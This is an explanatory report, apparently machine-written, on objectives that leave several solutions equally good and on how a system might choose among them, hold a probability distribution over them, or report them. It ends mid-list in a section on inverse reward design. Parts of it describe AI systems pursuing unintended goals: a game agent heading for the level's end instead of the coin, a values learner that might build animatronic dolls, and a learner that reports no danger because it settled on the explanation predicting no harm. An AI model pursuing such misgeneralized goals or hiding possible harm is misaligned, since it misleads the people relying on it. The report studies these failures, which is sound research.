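# How an AI System Should Represent and Report Several Equally Good Solutions to an Underspecified Objective

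## How an objective can leave several solutions equally good

Machine learning produces a program by adjusting it to examples, rather than by having people write out its rules. Whoever trains the program must choose an objective, a quantity that training lowers or raises. The objective is often a loss, which measures how far the program's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving feedback, the objective is a reward. A solution is whatever training produces, such as an image classifier, a way of playing a game or a language model. An optimum is a solution that no other solution beats on the objective.

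Many objectives are *underspecified*, meaning that several different solutions satisfy them equally well. For example, the equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, all equally valid. Requests can be underspecified too. A user who asks a language model to "make the report shorter" may want sentences trimmed or whole chapters removed, and either would make the report shorter. Having several solutions does no harm while they all behave alike. But they may behave differently on cases that training didn't cover, and then it matters which solution the system acts on and whether it reports that there were others.

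### The near-optimal set

A difference of a hundredth of a per cent in loss is seldom a reason to prefer one solution to another, so the standard definition allows a tolerance. Let F be the class of functions that training can choose from (all decision trees of a certain depth, say), let L(f) be the average loss of a function f on the training examples, and let f* be the function in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the near-optimal set is

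R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

which is to say, every function whose loss exceeds the best by at most ε. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give this definition and call the result the Rashomon set. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Breiman's own wording, which *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reprints, was that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate.

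The size of ε is a judgement. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of ε = 0.01, which admits every model within one percentage point of the best accuracy if the loss is the share of wrong answers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) advises keeping ε small enough that the extra loss has no practical significance, but otherwise as large as possible, since a larger set offers more models to choose from.

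The set need not be one connected region. Semenova and her co-authors point out that it can contain models from separate minima, that is, separate low regions of the loss. L can stand for either the loss on the training examples or the expected loss on unlimited data from the same source. A tie in expected loss will remain no matter how much more data of the same kind is collected.

The solutions in a large near-optimal set also don't necessarily disagree more than those in a small one, so counting solutions is a poor substitute for comparing what they do. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often gave smaller near-optimal sets than varying the order of the data, but the members of those smaller sets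 disagreed more on individual inputs.

### The tank classifier

An army wants a neural network that can tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Its photographers happen to photograph all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The trained network sorts the pictures perfectly, including those the researchers held back for testing. It may have learned to recognise types of tank, or it may equally have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

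| Photograph | In the training data? | Answer by tank type | Answer by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sun | yes | Soviet | Soviet |
| US tank, cloud | yes | US | US |
| US tank, sun | no | US | Soviet |
| Soviet tank, cloud | no | Soviet | US |

Suppose the classifier computes a score αt + βb, where t is 1 for a Soviet tank and 0 for a US tank, and b is 1 for a bright picture and 0 for a dim one. The score should be 1 for "Soviet" and 0 for "US". The cloudy US pictures score 0 whatever the weights are, and the sunny Soviet pictures score α + β. Every pair of weights with α + β = 1 therefore has zero loss, including tank type alone (α = 1, β = 0), brightness alone (α = 0, β = 1) and every mixture of the two. A US tank in sunshine then scores β, which the training data don't determine. Detecting this tie is harder for a real network, which receives pixels rather than t and b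 and would first have to learn to represent both features.

The story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, collects dozens of tellings and finds no primary source for any of them. The tellings disagree on the decade, the army, the landscape, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The earliest full printed version the essay found is a 1992 text by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend". *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about a separate search, ruled out a promising data set as the origin because of that text.

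Gwern's best guess is that the tank story began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. Fredkin recalled in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only separating bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suspicion, and the project Gwern thinks the talk was most likely about was already working with an image operation that removes absolute brightness.

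The tank story has kept changing in the alignment literature. In the Dreyfus version, the pictures show woods with and without tanks, and the tanks are in the sun. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) cites that version but puts the tanks under cloud. The Soviet and American tanks come from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), which also cites the Dreyfus version. The example works as a thought experiment whether or not it happened, and the fault it illustrates does occur. Gwern's essay mentions an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark.

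### Misspecified objectives and noisy data

An objective is misspecified when its best solution is not what its author wanted. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the ink carries extra information, and a classifier that ignores it must do worse on the training data. Even perfect optimisation would therefore miss the intended solution. In the tank example, the intended solution is an optimum, but nothing in training favours it over the others.

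D'Amour and colleagues test for this difference by training the same system several times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. If the objective conflicts with what its author wanted, every copy should show the same defect. If it is underspecified, the copies can score alike on held-out data but differ on tests of particular behaviours. The researchers found such variation in every application they studied, from computer vision to health records. However, agreement between copies does not show that the objective is fully specified. Brightness is a very simple feature, and if every copy of the tank classifier relied on it, the copies would agree on every photograph even though the objective would still be underspecified.

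The border also depends on the tolerance ε. Suppose trees hide a few tanks so well that no one can tell their type from the picture. Classifying by tank type, the intended solution, now produces a few errors, while classifying by brightness still produces none. If ε is large enough to allow those errors, both solutions stay in the near-optimal set. If ε is smaller, the intended solution drops out, and the same photographs give a misspecified objective.

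Noise in the data is different from a tie between solutions. *JUCAL* (2026) describes *aleatoric* uncertainty as randomness in the process that generates the data, such as labels that are wrong by chance, and *epistemic* uncertainty as lack of knowledge about that process. If a clerk mislabels one tank photograph in twenty at random, no classifier can predict which ones, and knowing what the army meant would not help. The tie between tank type and brightness is epistemic, because knowing what the army meant would resolve it.

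*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that "reducible with enough data", a common shorthand for epistemic uncertainty, is wrong as a definition, because whether uncertainty shrinks depends on where the new data come from. In the tank example, a million more photographs from the same two days would not break the tie, but one labelled photograph of a US tank in sunshine would.

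Apicella and colleagues credit *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* with showing that noisier data tend to enlarge the set of near-optimal solutions. An army whose clerk labels data carelessly may well face more rival solutions, but if it corrected the labels, it still would not know whether its network had learned tank type or brightness.

### Parameters, functions and goals

"Several solutions" can mean three things, and arguments about ties often slide between them.

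Different values of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can compute the same function, and a tie between such values makes no difference to behaviour. For example, if the classifier above stored its weight α as a product of two numbers, then 2 × 0.5 and 1 × 1 would give identical scores on every possible photograph.

A function (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) based on tank type and one based on brightness fit the training data equally well, but they give different outputs for the two rows of the table that the training data lack. Behaviour on familiar cases can completely conceal such a difference. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several policies (rules for choosing actions) to imitate one expert and verified that they all behaved identically in the task, so any differences were internal. Ensembles of these policies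 could still outperform single policies when conditions shifted, which suggests that some of the internal differences affected behaviour in new situations.

Several goals can fit the same training equally well. The usual example is a video game in which a program earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin, and in training the coin sits at the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts that the program learned to go to the end of the level. "Collect the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same moves until someone puts the coin elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title phrase for cases in which a program competently pursues an undesired goal that performed well in training, even though the specification was correct. The paper contrasts this with specification gaming, where the designers' specification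 was itself flawed. Usage varies, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that goal misspecification often results from under-specification. In this report's terms, the coin reward's only flaw is that the training levels underspecify it.

Solutions at different levels do not correspond one to one, because many policies can be optimal for the same goal and a single policy can fit many goals. If a researcher trains fifty networks for an army as a precaution, they may have different parameters but all be brightness detectors. The researcher then has only one solution at the level that matters to the army.

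### How the question entered alignment research

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, encountered this problem when considering how a system could learn human values from examples. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine training data in which happy people are labeled "good" and needless suffering is labeled "bad". The simplest rule that fits the data may be that human-shaped things displaying happiness are good, and a system that followed it might build cheap animatronic dolls. Under the heading "Ambiguity Identification", they ask how a system could identify the dimensions its training data don't cover and ask its operators about them.

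Soares pointed out a problem with this a year later. Training data leave out countless dimensions, most of them unimportant. A system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers had lost interest. Humans find it obvious which gaps matter, but the data do not contain that knowledge, so it has to come from somewhere else.

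In 2016 Taylor and colleagues posed the problem of "inductive ambiguity identification", which is how to train machine learning systems to detect cases that the training data leave highly underdetermined and notify us of them. For example, they wanted a tank classifier to recognise that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days. They judged that most existing methods assumed either a very simple class of hypotheses or future data that resemble the past, and that practical cases satisfy neither assumption.

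A system can query its user diligently and still miss the ambiguity, because a method can be very good at locating the boundary of one idea without checking whether a second idea also fits the data. Suppose the tank classifier is sorting pictures by brightness and queries the user about borderline cases, which are blank images of medium grey. The baffled user answers "not a tank" each time, and the classifier learns to count only very bright pictures as tanks. Each answer makes the brightness cutoff more precise, but brightness is the wrong feature. A better query would distinguish between the two ideas, such as a picture of a US tank in the sun, or a direct question about whether the pictures were about tanks or weather.

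### Four views of what the system should do

The rest of this report uses four terms. A *posterior* is the set of probabilities of competing hypotheses after taking the data into account. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the data don't change their relative probabilities. A *MAP estimate* (for maximum a posteriori) is the single hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, reported without the others. An *ensemble* is several models trained for the same task and used together. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the statements a calibrated system makes with 80% confidence are true.

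When several solutions are equally good, some argue that the system should choose one by a stated rule, such as taking the simplest that fits. Critics reply that this discards information, and they would have the system keep a probability distribution over the solutions and report from that. A more cautious proposal is to keep the whole set without assigning probabilities, answer where its members agree, and withhold an answer where they differ, as in KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The system can also ask which solution was meant, on the ground that only the person who set the objective has the missing information.

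The choice among these depends largely on facts. If tied solutions hardly ever behave differently, choosing one does little harm, and the alternatives take a lot of effort to guard against a rare problem. If people often have no single goal in mind, a question to the user may have no answer, and there may be no single goal for more data to identify. It is also unclear whether the usual training method, which adjusts one set of parameters step by step to lower the loss, can produce a system that holds several solutions. A probability, a refusal to answer or a question to the user is useful only if it appears when there really is a tie, and this has to be checked both for classifiers and for the language models people now use.

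## The case for choosing one solution by a stated rule

A tank classifier in use has to return some answer for a US tank in sunshine, but its training data don't determine which. The data contain only Soviet tanks in sunshine and US tanks in dim light. Each of the other two kinds of photograph could take either label, so four rules fit the data perfectly: go by tank type, go by brightness, answer "Soviet" if the tank is Soviet or the photograph is bright, or answer "Soviet" only if both are true. Two of these rules label the sunny US tank Soviet and two label it American. The rules split evenly in this way on any unseen input, as long as the learner may use every rule that fits. A learner with no preference among those rules therefore can't generalise from its examples.

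Every working learner has such a preference, which researchers call an inductive bias. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines inductive biases as the properties of a learning algorithm that determine which model it returns for a given data set. If the designer doesn't choose a bias deliberately, one will still arise from the network's architecture, its starting weights and the order of the examples. People who favour choosing one solution conclude that, since something always breaks the tie, designers should use a good rule to do so and tell users what the rule was.

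A good rule for choosing one solution depends on knowledge of the task that the examples don't contain. Accuracy on familiar data can't decide between tied solutions, because they are equally accurate there, and no single bias suits every task. Teney and colleagues point out that a classifier meant to recognise birds in street scenes should use shape and ignore the background, while colour or texture may work better for traffic signs.

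### Rules for breaking ties

The best-known rule is to prefer the simplest solution that fits. There are few simple rules, so it would be a coincidence if a bad one fitted a lot of data. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share e of photographs. It has a chance of (1 − e)ⁿ of fitting n independent photographs without a mistake. Fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ rules have a description of k bits or less, so the chance that any rule this short, with an error rate of e or more, fits all n photographs is below

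2ᵏ⁺¹ × (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.1 and n = 200, this comes to about one in 700,000 for rules of up to 10 bits. For rules of up to 40 bits, the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no assurance.

However, different measures of simplicity can lead to different solutions. In the classifier that computes αt + βb, where t stands for tank type and b for brightness, every pair of weights with α + β = 1 fits the data. Preferring fewer features leaves two candidates, tank type alone and brightness alone. Preferring small weights, measured by α² + β², gives α = β = ½, so the sunny US tank scores ½, halfway between the labels. The result of preferring small weights also depends on the units. If bright pictures have b = 10 instead of 1, the condition becomes α + 10β = 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are α = 1/101 and β = 10/101. The classifier then depends mostly on brightness, and it labels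 the same tank "Soviet" with a score of 100/101.

A designer can instead add requirements until fewer solutions remain. For example, adding a labelled photograph of a US tank in sunshine, with t = 0, b = 1 and a target score of 0, forces β to be 0 and α to be 1. After training, the designer can also run stress tests, like those D'Amour and colleagues ran on copies of the same system, and discard the copies that fail. Both methods require someone to know which cases to include.

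The designer can also use a secondary criterion, selecting the member of the near-optimal set R(ε) that scores lowest on a second measure, such as unfairness or complexity. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that when many models are equally accurate, developers can pursue other values without giving up accuracy. Rudin and co-authors made a similar case in 2024 for simpler models and for users' preferences. Suppose two lending models are both right 80% of the time. One wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants in one district and 4% in another, and the other wrongly refuses 8% in both. A lender who cares about equal treatment can choose the second model without losing accuracy.

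A secondary criterion helps only if it distinguishes between the solutions that matter. A tank classifier that uses the rule "Soviet if the average pixel is bright" is about as interpretable as a classifier can be, so a preference for interpretability would favour it over a network that recognises turrets. An advantage of the brightness rule is that an officer could read it and reject it.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function (a rule that scores states or actions) from someone's behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In 2008, Ziebart and co-authors proposed using the maximum entropy rule, which matches the observed behaviour on chosen features and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible over courses of action. It does this by maximising the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each course of action.

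For example, suppose a driver can take route A, route B or a toll road, and the only recorded feature is toll use, which occurs on one trip in five. Any split of the remaining 80% between A and B fits, and maximum entropy gives each 40%. In Ziebart's model, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the toll lowers the reward by ln 2, or about 0.69. The output is a distribution over routes, but the rule has still selected one explanation and dropped others, such as a driver who takes A on 70% of trips and B on 10%.

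The rule is attractive because it adds no preference between A and B that the records don't support. But an even split depends on how someone lists the options. If a new map divides A into two variants, each of the three toll-free routes gets a third of the 80%, and A's total rises from 40% to about 53%, although the driver's behaviour hasn't changed.

A designer can also choose a solution by lottery. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes a formal lottery from picking, in which a person relies on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The random seed in ordinary training resembles picking more than a lottery, because nobody lists the candidates or sets their chances beforehand. *Why Be Random?* supports randomising on grounds other than fairness, because a random device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even if the agent is otherwise ideal.

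### Picking and choosing

For some ties, it doesn't matter which rule the designer uses. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined such cases in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition, in which people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent but take something anyway.

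In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a bowl of sweets that all seem identical to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. She quotes Leibniz's objection that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things, because a choice must have a reason. But if you waited for a reason to prefer one sweet, you would end up with none, which is the outcome you like least. So you have a good reason to take a sweet, even though you have no reason to pick one over another.

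Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, is more doubtful and thinks "rational" is moot for picking, because nobody could deduce from a person's prior commitments which option they will pick. That seems right about which sweet a person takes, but it doesn't count against the decision to stop deliberating and take one.

One argument against reporting ties is that some give the user nothing to act on. A shopper who doesn't care which of two identical tins of soup they get doesn't need to know there were two. Nor does a classifier's user need to know that its weight could be stored as 2 × 0.5 or as 1 × 1, since both equal 1. A system that reported every such tie would bury its user in useless messages.

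The difficulty is knowing whether the options really are equal. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's papers, Pettigrew explains that people's reasons can be balanced either because the differences between the options don't affect their value or because people don't know what the differences are. Two tins of soup may be a case of the first kind. Tank type and brightness are a case of the second, because they have equal loss but the army is not indifferent between them and would say so if asked. A system that treats equal loss as equal value mistakes its own lack of information for the army's indifference.

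The stakes also matter. Ullmann-Margalit notes that picking is not always trivial. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, discuss the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of a person whose reasons for becoming a trapeze artist and for becoming a philosopher are evenly matched. Chang thinks it would be a mistake simply to pick. Her case may not involve true equality, since two options can be neither equal nor ranked. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* distinguishes this situation from indifference.

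The 1977 paper's most useful point for a designer may be about how people handle recurring ties. Pettigrew describes shoppers who decide once that they will always take the left-hand tin. There can be good reasons for this second-order decision, a decision about how to decide, even when there are none for taking any particular tin. The presumption of innocence has the same form. Courts acquit when the evidence is balanced, partly because judges who broke ties haphazardly might discriminate, and partly because society would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A lender could likewise decide in advance to grant the loan whenever its near-optimal models disagree about an applicant.

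Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, proposes judging such policies by the burden of making decisions together with the harm from mistakes, but warns that no single scale measures both. Flipping a coin takes little thought before or during the decision, but it may produce too many errors or too much unfairness. Rules take a lot of thought beforehand and very little afterwards, so they suit large numbers of similar decisions, such as those an automated classifier makes. This is a better argument for a stated rule than the analogy with tins of soup, because it still applies when the tied solutions differ in ways that people care about.

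### Reconciling models that disagree

Some designers train several models and let them vote. Swanepoel and Corks note that an odd number of models prevents ties on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. Ties are harder to avoid when there are more possible answers. Voting also doesn't change the individual models, so a rejected loan applicant may still learn that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

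Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, edit the models' predictions until they agree. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, builds on an argument by Roth and co-authors that when two models differ substantially over a group of cases, at least one of them must be doing worse than it could on that group. It uses validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training, and it works as follows:

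1. Find the pair of models whose predicted probabilities differ most on average.
2. Collect the validation cases where the first model's prediction is higher by more than a set threshold, and those where the second's is. Keep the larger group.
3. Compare both models with the true labels in that group. The measure is the Brier loss, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The model with the higher loss is the one to correct.
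4. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group by λ(y − p) + (1 − λ)(c − p). Here p is its average prediction, y is the average label, c is the average prediction of all the models before any editing, and λ sets how much the labels count relative to the consensus.
5. Keep the shift only if it lowers the model's loss on the group by a minimum amount. If it does, apply the same shift to new cases where these two models differ in the same direction.

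The procedure repeats until the models nearly agree, no correction passes the test, or the number of rounds reaches a limit. For example, suppose the model being corrected predicts an average repayment probability of 0.70 for a group, 45% of the group repaid, and the consensus was 0.50. With λ = ½, the shift is ½(0.45 − 0.70) + ½(0.50 − 0.70) = −0.225, which lowers the average prediction to 0.475.

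The researchers tested this on four data sets, with ten random seeds for each. They trained a varied pool of models, including logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks, and kept the 25 with the lowest validation loss. This only approximates a near-optimal set, because a model can be among the 25 even if its loss is much higher than the best model's. In the table, disagreement is the share of cases on which two models' probabilities differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs. The percentages are changes relative to averaging the 25 unedited models.

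| Data set (what the models predict) | Records | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model | Accuracy with a random model for each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 32,561 | −99.67% | +0.28% | +0.37% | −0.95% |
| COMPAS (reoffending within two years) | 6,172 | −99.77% | −0.73% | +0.43% | −3.29% |
| Folk Mobility (mobility) | 34,491 | −90.53% | +0.99% | −0.06% | −1.17% |
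| Folk Travel (travel time) | 88,071 | −96.06% | +2.58% | +2.61% | −4.16% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But choosing the model with the best validation accuracy takes much less work and gave more accurate results on three of the four data sets. The argument for reconciling has to be that people get the same answer whichever model in the pool the lender uses. That argument applies only within the pool, because the measures don't compare the pool's consensus with one that another team might reach from different models.

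Haghighat and colleagues add two methods to pairwise reconciliation. Local patching finds the validation cases most similar to a new case and shifts a model's prediction if its errors on those cases mostly point the same way. Outlier correction changes labels that the models confidently contradict. The researchers report that combining the methods preserves accuracy and often improves it. Compared with averaging, combining all three methods preserved or improved accuracy on three data sets. But adding local patching alone to pairwise reconciliation lowered accuracy on every data set, and on Folk Travel it turned a gain of 2.58% into a loss of 2.34%.

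The researchers' main evidence for patching is that it brought predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. They measured this by the absolute gap between prediction and outcome, which is a poor measure for probabilities because it rewards overconfidence. If 60% of similar people repaid, the accurate prediction of 0.6 has an average gap of 0.48, while a prediction of 1 has an average gap of only 0.4. Plain majority voting, which pushes predictions towards 0 and 1, beat every new method on this measure in all four data sets.

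Reconciliation would not help the tank classifier. If the validation photographs come from the same two days as the training photographs, a model that uses tank type and a model that uses brightness agree on all of them, so the procedure would find no disagreement and stop. Outlier correction could do harm. Suppose the training data included one photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud, and most of the models had learned to use brightness. They would confidently label the tank American, and the method would change the photograph's label to match, destroying the only evidence that could distinguish the two solutions.

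### What a fixed rule can get wrong

A preference for simplicity would very likely select brightness too, because brightness is just the average of the pixels, while recognising a type of tank requires finding the tank and telling one hull from another. The mathematical case for simple rules does not prevent this, because it limits the chance of selecting a rule that makes many mistakes on photographs from the same source, and the brightness rule makes none on those photographs.

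Defenders of choosing can fairly reply that the designer should have specified more, but the designer first has to notice what is missing. To help with this, Teney and colleagues train several models at once and penalise any two whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. A model that uses only tank type and one that uses only brightness would avoid this penalty, because changing a picture's brightness affects only the output of the brightness model. A second penalty keeps the models from relying on changes that never occur in natural images. Someone can then compare the models and select one, or combine the useful features of several into a single model. The selection still needs outside information, such as an expert's judgement or test data from new conditions.

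Another objection is that many institutions may use the same rule. Suppose one of five equally accurate lending models rejects an applicant whom the other four accept. If ten lenders use the same rule and it selects the model that rejects her, she can't get a loan from any of them. If each lender instead picks one of the five models at random, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Random selection may not reduce the average number of rejections across all applicants, but it leaves far fewer people unable to get a loan from any lender because of an arbitrary choice.

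Whether a lottery is fair depends on what it decides. Sunstein mentions lotteries for jury service and the military, where the candidates may be equally suitable. Hardly anyone would accept a lottery for verdicts, because the defendant either did it or didn't. Lending is in between. There is a fact about whether an applicant will repay, but drawing a new model for each case lowered accuracy on all four data sets in the table, which suggests that a lottery wastes some of the available evidence about it. A lender could avoid part of this loss by drawing only from models very close to the best. It should also draw once and keep the result, or applicants could reapply until they were lucky.

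Disclosure seems the easiest reply, since it leaves the choice as it is and lets other people object to it. To make the notice useful, the designers would have to report that a second model fits the data equally well and that the two models give opposite answers for a US tank on a sunny day. An officer who read only that they "chose the simplest model that fits the data" would learn nothing about sunshine. Somebody has to find the second model before anyone can report it, so a designer who intends to disclose ties can't train one solution and stop there.

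## The case for keeping a probability distribution over solutions

When a designer finds a second solution, the system can keep both and assign a probability to each. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues for this for safety reasons. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that a certain action will cause harm. Ordinary training objectives give a learner the same score whichever explanation it puts all its confidence in. If the learner happens to settle on the one that doesn't predict harm, it will report no danger, even though the data didn't rule it out. Averaging over both explanations would show a substantial probability of harm.

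### Bayes' rule and what to report

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after taking data D into account:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the designer of the tank classifier gives a prior of 0.7 to the brightness rule and 0.3 to the tank-type rule. Both rules predict every training label with certainty, so both likelihoods are 1. The posterior probability of the brightness rule is 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.7, the same as its prior.

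This posterior has two modes, or separate peaks. Faced with a US tank in sunshine, the system could report any of the following:

| Report | Output for a US tank in sunshine |
|---|---|
| MAP estimate | "Soviet" |
| Posterior average | Soviet with probability 0.7 |
| Posterior with its modes listed | 0.7 for brightness, which gives "Soviet"; 0.3 for tank type, which gives "US" |

The posterior average weights each hypothesis's prediction by that hypothesis's probability. The officer can see from it that the answer is uncertain, but not why. If the army had definitely meant brightness and a clerk had mislabelled 30% of the photographs, the average would also be 0.7.

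Averages also hide how strongly the answers are correlated. For 100 photographs of US tanks in sunshine, an average probability of 0.7 that each tank is Soviet suggests about 70 Soviet labels. But classifying by brightness labels all 100 as Soviet and classifying by tank type labels none, so an officer who plans for 70 will be wrong either way. Listing the modes avoids this, but someone has to work out what each mode means, because a peak in the distribution of a network's weights doesn't show which rule the network uses.

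If labels are always correct and the army labels a sunny US tank "US", the probability of brightness falls to 0 and tank type gets all the probability. If one label in twenty is wrong at random, the weight is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for brightness and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for tank type, so the probability of tank type rises from 0.3 to 0.285 / (0.035 + 0.285) ≈ 0.89. A second such label raises it above 0.99.

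A single label is enough only because there are two hypotheses. A third rule, "Soviet only if the tank is Soviet and the photograph is bright", also labels the sunny US tank correctly, so ruling it out requires a labeled photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud. The designer also has to choose the right photograph to ask about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that asking for labels where a single model is least certain can miss it, because a model that has learned a misleading feature is confident about the cases it gets wrong. A posterior that includes both the misleading rule and the correct one is least certain where they disagree.

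### Approximating the posterior in neural networks

A neural network may have millions of weights, and an exact posterior would have to cover every possible setting of them. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) explains that the MAP estimate is much easier to find. Training only has to minimise −log P(θ) − Σ log P(y | x, θ), where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over the training examples. The second term is an ordinary loss, and the first penalises weights that the prior makes improbable.

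The *Laplace approximation* measures how steeply a trained network's loss rises as the weights change, then fits a bell-shaped distribution around the one minimum that training found. The distribution is wide in directions where the loss hardly rises, so it can be enough to detect a tie. In the classifier that computes αt + βb, if the prior for each weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data have almost no noise, then β has a posterior mean of ½ and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Since β is also the sunny US tank's score, the approximation correctly shows wide uncertainty about that tank.

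That works because the solutions lie along one connected valley. If networks that recognise tanks and networks that measure brightness occupy separate low regions of the loss, a bell curve around a brightness network covers only other brightness networks with slightly different cutoffs, and the 0.3 for tank type is lost.

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training. If the designer keeps doing this after training, the same input gives varying outputs, and their spread serves as an estimate of uncertainty. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues mentioned this as progress on ambiguity, because other researchers had shown that dropout approximates a kind of Bayesian model. But all the reduced networks come from the same full network, and *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that the full network may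 focus on just one mode.

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Fort and colleagues compared such networks with variations on a single trained network, which they produced by dropout, by moving the weights in random directions, and by sampling weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution. They measured how often two networks labeled the same image differently, adjusting for accuracy. On three standard image datasets, the separately trained networks disagreed more than the variations did, and the gap widened on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

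Ensembles can miss a mode too, because the share of members that find a solution depends on the training process and needn't match that solution's posterior probability. Suppose each run has a 95% chance of learning brightness and a 5% chance of learning tank type. An ensemble of five has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of containing no tank-type network. A very large ensemble would contain some, but it would give brightness a probability of 0.95 even if the designer's prior were 0.7. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) makes the general point that a deep ensemble doesn't converge to the true posterior however many members it has.

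The same paper reports that deep ensembles nevertheless outperform methods that fit a simple distribution to the weights. Computation is a bigger obstacle. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that ensembles commonly have five members, which take five times the computation of one, and that adding more brings diminishing returns. The survey also describes a variant that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, which brings the ensemble closer to a posterior.

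Researchers have tried to improve on ensembles by exploring the region around each member, to capture both several modes and the uncertainty within each. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) tested this on networks pretrained to approximate Bayesian inference. On data within the pretraining range, plain ensembles scored 1.7% to 3.1% better than their average member on the probability they gave to correct answers. They achieved most of the attainable gain and took the same amount of computation to run, so the more elaborate methods added little.

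These gains depend on the ensemble members making different predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They agreed even on data unlike their training data, where their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) warns that members this similar give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

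An ensemble sometimes reveals a tie. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes ensembles of three networks trained to classify images of digits that contained a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label. When the shortcut was perfect, each network was fully confident on nearly all the test images, but the networks completely disagreed. Averaging their predictions would make this look like ordinary uncertainty, while listing each network's answer shows three incompatible solutions. The networks disagreed strongly only when the shortcut was strong.

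### Inverse reward design

The same reasoning applies to goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the one she intended. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

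Inverse reward design works as follows:

1. The robot works out how it would behave if it followed Alice's written reward w̃ in the environment she had in mind. It summarises this behaviour as φ̃, the expected amount of each feature, such as steps on grass.
2. It considers candidate rewards w that Alice might have intended. Each is a list of weights on the features, so w · φ̃ is how good the behaviour would be if w were her real goal.
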